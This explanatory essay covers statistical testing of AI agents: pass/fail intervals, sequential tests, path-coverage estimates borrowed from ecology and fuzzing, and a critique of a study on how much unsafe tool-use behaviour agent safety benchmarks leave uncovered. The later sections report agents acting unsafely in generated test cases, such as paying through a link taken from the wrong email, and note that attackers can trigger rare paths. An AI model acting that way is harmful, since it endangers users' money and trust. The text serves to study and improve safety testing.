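One sighting is enough when a failure should never happen. For ordinary mistakes, the tester has to decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. *AgentAssay*, a preprint by a single author, proposes three verdicts instead of two. The tester runs the same task n times, calculates the share of successes s, and computes a 95% Wilson interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true success rate:

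[s + z²/2n ± z · √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the assistant has to succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, with an interval from 83% to 94%. After 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85% and the assistant passes.

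Strict thresholds take many runs to pass, even if every run succeeds. The assistant needs 73 successes in a row to pass a threshold of 95%, and 381 to pass one of 99%. These numbers are higher than the earlier 59 and 299 because the interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, while the earlier formula allowed 5% on one side.

A tester can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a success rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The tester keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of the results' probability at an 80% success rate divided by their probability at 90%. Each success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693. The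 agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89.

An agent can therefore pass after 20 successes in a row or fail after five failures in a row. The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. *AgentAssay* reports averages of 52 and 34, but its own formula gives about 54 for both.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. With the same error risks, *AgentAssay*'s formula gives the number of runs of each version as

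n = 8.56 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two rates. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version. An increase in unsafe actions from 2% to 30% takes only about 26, but an increase from 5% to 10% takes about 470.

*AgentAssay* reports an experiment with four models and three kinds of task, in which the sequential test always stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than a fixed 100. However, the agents succeeded in every run, so the test's score moved by the same amount each time and reached its limit as early as possible. The 78% reduction is therefore the figure for an agent that never fails. An agent whose success rate is close to the threshold would need many more runs.

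The same experiment compared pass/fail tests with "behavioural fingerprints", lists of numbers that describe each run, such as its tool use, number of steps and cost. The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time and the pass/fail tests never did. But the success rate had not changed, so the pass/fail tests had nothing to detect, and the changes the fingerprints picked up may have been harmless. *AgentAssay* also reports that its full system needs no new runs because it reuses recorded ones, though it notes that a new version of an agent has no recorded runs. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults, which would be a better test of the method, were still in preparation.

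### Estimating the number of unseen paths

With a covering array, the tester knows how many pairs there are. Nobody knows how many paths an agent can take, so a tester who has seen 60 can't say what share that is. *AgentAssay* treats a path as the sequence of actions and tools in a run, ignoring the arguments, and divides the number of distinct paths seen by an estimate of the total. The estimate comes from Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

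total ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many paths have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up yet.

Suppose the office assistant takes 60 distinct paths in 200 runs, 35 of them once and 10 twice. The Chao1 estimate is 60 + 35²/20, or about 121 paths in total, so the tests have covered about 49% of them.

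A related formula, the Good-Turing estimate, puts the probability that the next run will take a new path at f₁/n, or 35/200 = 17.5%. The reason is that any of the 200 runs could have come last, and its path would then have been new only if no other run had taken it. This is true of 35 runs.

So the tests may have missed half of the assistant's paths, yet about 82.5% of future runs should follow a path the tester has already seen, because a few common paths make up most runs. The Good-Turing figure is more informative for ordinary use, since the coverage ratio gives rare and common paths equal weight.

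The coverage ratio also tends to be too high, because Chao1 gives a lower bound. If path i has probability pᵢ, the expected numbers of paths seen zero times, once and twice in n runs are

- F₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
- F₁ = Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
- F₂ = Σ ½n(n − 1) · pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that (Σxy)² is at most Σx² · Σy², then gives

F₀ ≥ (n − 1)/n · F₁² / (2F₂).

The factor (n − 1)/n is nearly 1, so the right-hand side is what Chao1 adds to the paths already seen. The two sides are equal only if all paths are equally likely. Some of an agent's paths are far more likely than others, so the true number of unseen paths can be much larger than Chao1's estimate.

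For example, suppose the assistant also has 10,000 paths that each occur in one run out of a million. Together they make up 1% of runs, so about two of them will appear in 200 runs. Without those two, the tester would have seen 58 paths, 33 of them once, and Chao1 would have estimated a total of about 112. The 10,000 rare paths raise that estimate only to 121, even though the tests have covered less than 1% of all paths.

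With so few runs, the ratio is also unstable. If seven paths rather than ten had occurred twice, it would have been 41%, and with thirteen it would have been 56%. The ratio can also fall when a run finds a new path. If run 201 does so, the ratio drops from 49.5% to 48.5%, because the estimated total grows faster than the number of paths seen. If run 201 instead repeats a path seen only once before, the ratio rises to 53%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that the ratio can fall, but it reports no path coverage values from its experiments.

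The result also depends on what counts as a path. If the tester treated the text of every email as part of the path, nearly all 200 runs would be unique, and the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 100%. If only the first tool call counted, the assistant would have at most five paths, and the tests would soon cover them all. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition of a path.

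### Species discovery in fuzzing

These estimates came into software testing from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the path it exercises is its species. The ecologist can't catch every insect, but can use the rare species in the sample to estimate how many species haven't been caught.

Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, for a week on a library that processes images. The estimated totals for the first two rows follow from the other counts he gives:

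| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 6,371 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | about 5,200 | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 | 99.7% |

After 24 hours, AFL had found 95 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 95 in 124.8 million. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path about every 15 minutes. Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably stop there.

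The estimated total was less reliable. The 24-hour estimate was about 5,200 paths, but AFL later found 5,392, as can happen with a lower bound. The 12-hour estimate was too high by almost a thousand. A likely reason is that AFL keeps changing how it generates inputs to concentrate on those that led to new paths, while the formulas assume that each path's probability stays the same. Böhme found that this bias shrinks as the number of inputs grows, but agent tests usually have hundreds of runs rather than millions.

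Testers can also use the estimates to predict how much they would gain from more runs. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen paths, the expected number of new paths in m further runs is

f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n · f₀ + f₁))ᵐ].

For the office assistant, this predicts about 27 new paths in another 200 runs. Such forecasts can miss sudden changes. Ten minutes into the week, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. AFL had actually run 83.3% by then, because it had found a more productive kind of input.

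*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same approach to mutation testing, treating each mutant as a species to estimate how many mutants can be killed at all.

Böhme also uses the Good-Turing estimate to put an upper bound on the remaining risk. If no run has failed so far, every kind of failing run is still unseen, so the chance that the next run fails can't exceed the chance that it shows something new. For the assistant, that bound is 17.5%. The formula from the start of this section gives a much lower bound of 1.5%, with 95% confidence, after 200 clean runs. The Good-Turing bound is lower only if fewer than three paths have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for estimating how much unfamiliar behaviour remains than how often the agent fails.

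Böhme assumes that the same input always follows the same path, but an agent can take different paths on the same input. He suggests treating random choices as part of the input, which works for an agent if every run draws its task independently from a fixed collection. The estimates then apply only to that collection and that version of the agent. If all 200 runs used the same task, the 17.5% would apply only to that task.

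Neither estimate applies to runs that an attacker influences, because both predict only what the tester would find by continuing to sample in the same way. A path that occurs once in a million ordinary runs hardly affects the 17.5%, even if an attacker can trigger it at will.

### How much existing benchmarks leave uncovered

These estimates also cannot account for kinds of task the tester never included. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in four environments from each of three published benchmarks of how safely agents use tools.

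For each benchmark test, a language model wrote a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour, and the researchers condensed these rules into a short list. Another model generated 500 new test cases per environment by first listing sequences of tool calls and ways they could go wrong, then writing requests that ordinary users might make. In one case, the agent had to answer an email about an invoice using the payment link from that email. It replied to the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

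The researchers then added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each case that the agent now handled safely. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases still unsafe at the end. The table shows averages over the four environments of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
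| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered, but for AgentHarm the rate was below 20% in every environment with every model. The rate is also a share of the generated cases, and nobody knows what share of all unsafe behaviour those cases represent.

The rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, it was 56% for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for GPT-5, a much stronger model. GPT-5's rate ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across the five environments in which the researchers tested it. They attribute these low rates partly to GPT-5's ability to apply the rules to new situations. A case can therefore count as uncovered because a weak model failed to follow a relevant rule, even if the benchmark tested for that problem.

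In two environments, Chen and colleagues also measured how the rate changed as the number of generated cases grew from 10 to 100. It rose at first and then levelled off, and they interpret this as gradually approaching fuller coverage of the unsafe behaviour. But the rate is the share of cases that end in unsafe behaviour, so if it levels off at 40%, four of every ten further cases still end that way. A count of distinct problems, like the count of distinct paths, would better show whether those cases reveal new problems or repeat old ones.

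The procedure can also miss intermittent failures, because it retests each case after every added rule and removes the case the first time the agent behaves safely. If the agent acts unsafely in 80% of runs of a case and none of ten rules changes that rate, it has only an 11% chance of acting unsafely in all ten retests, so the audit will probably count the case as covered.
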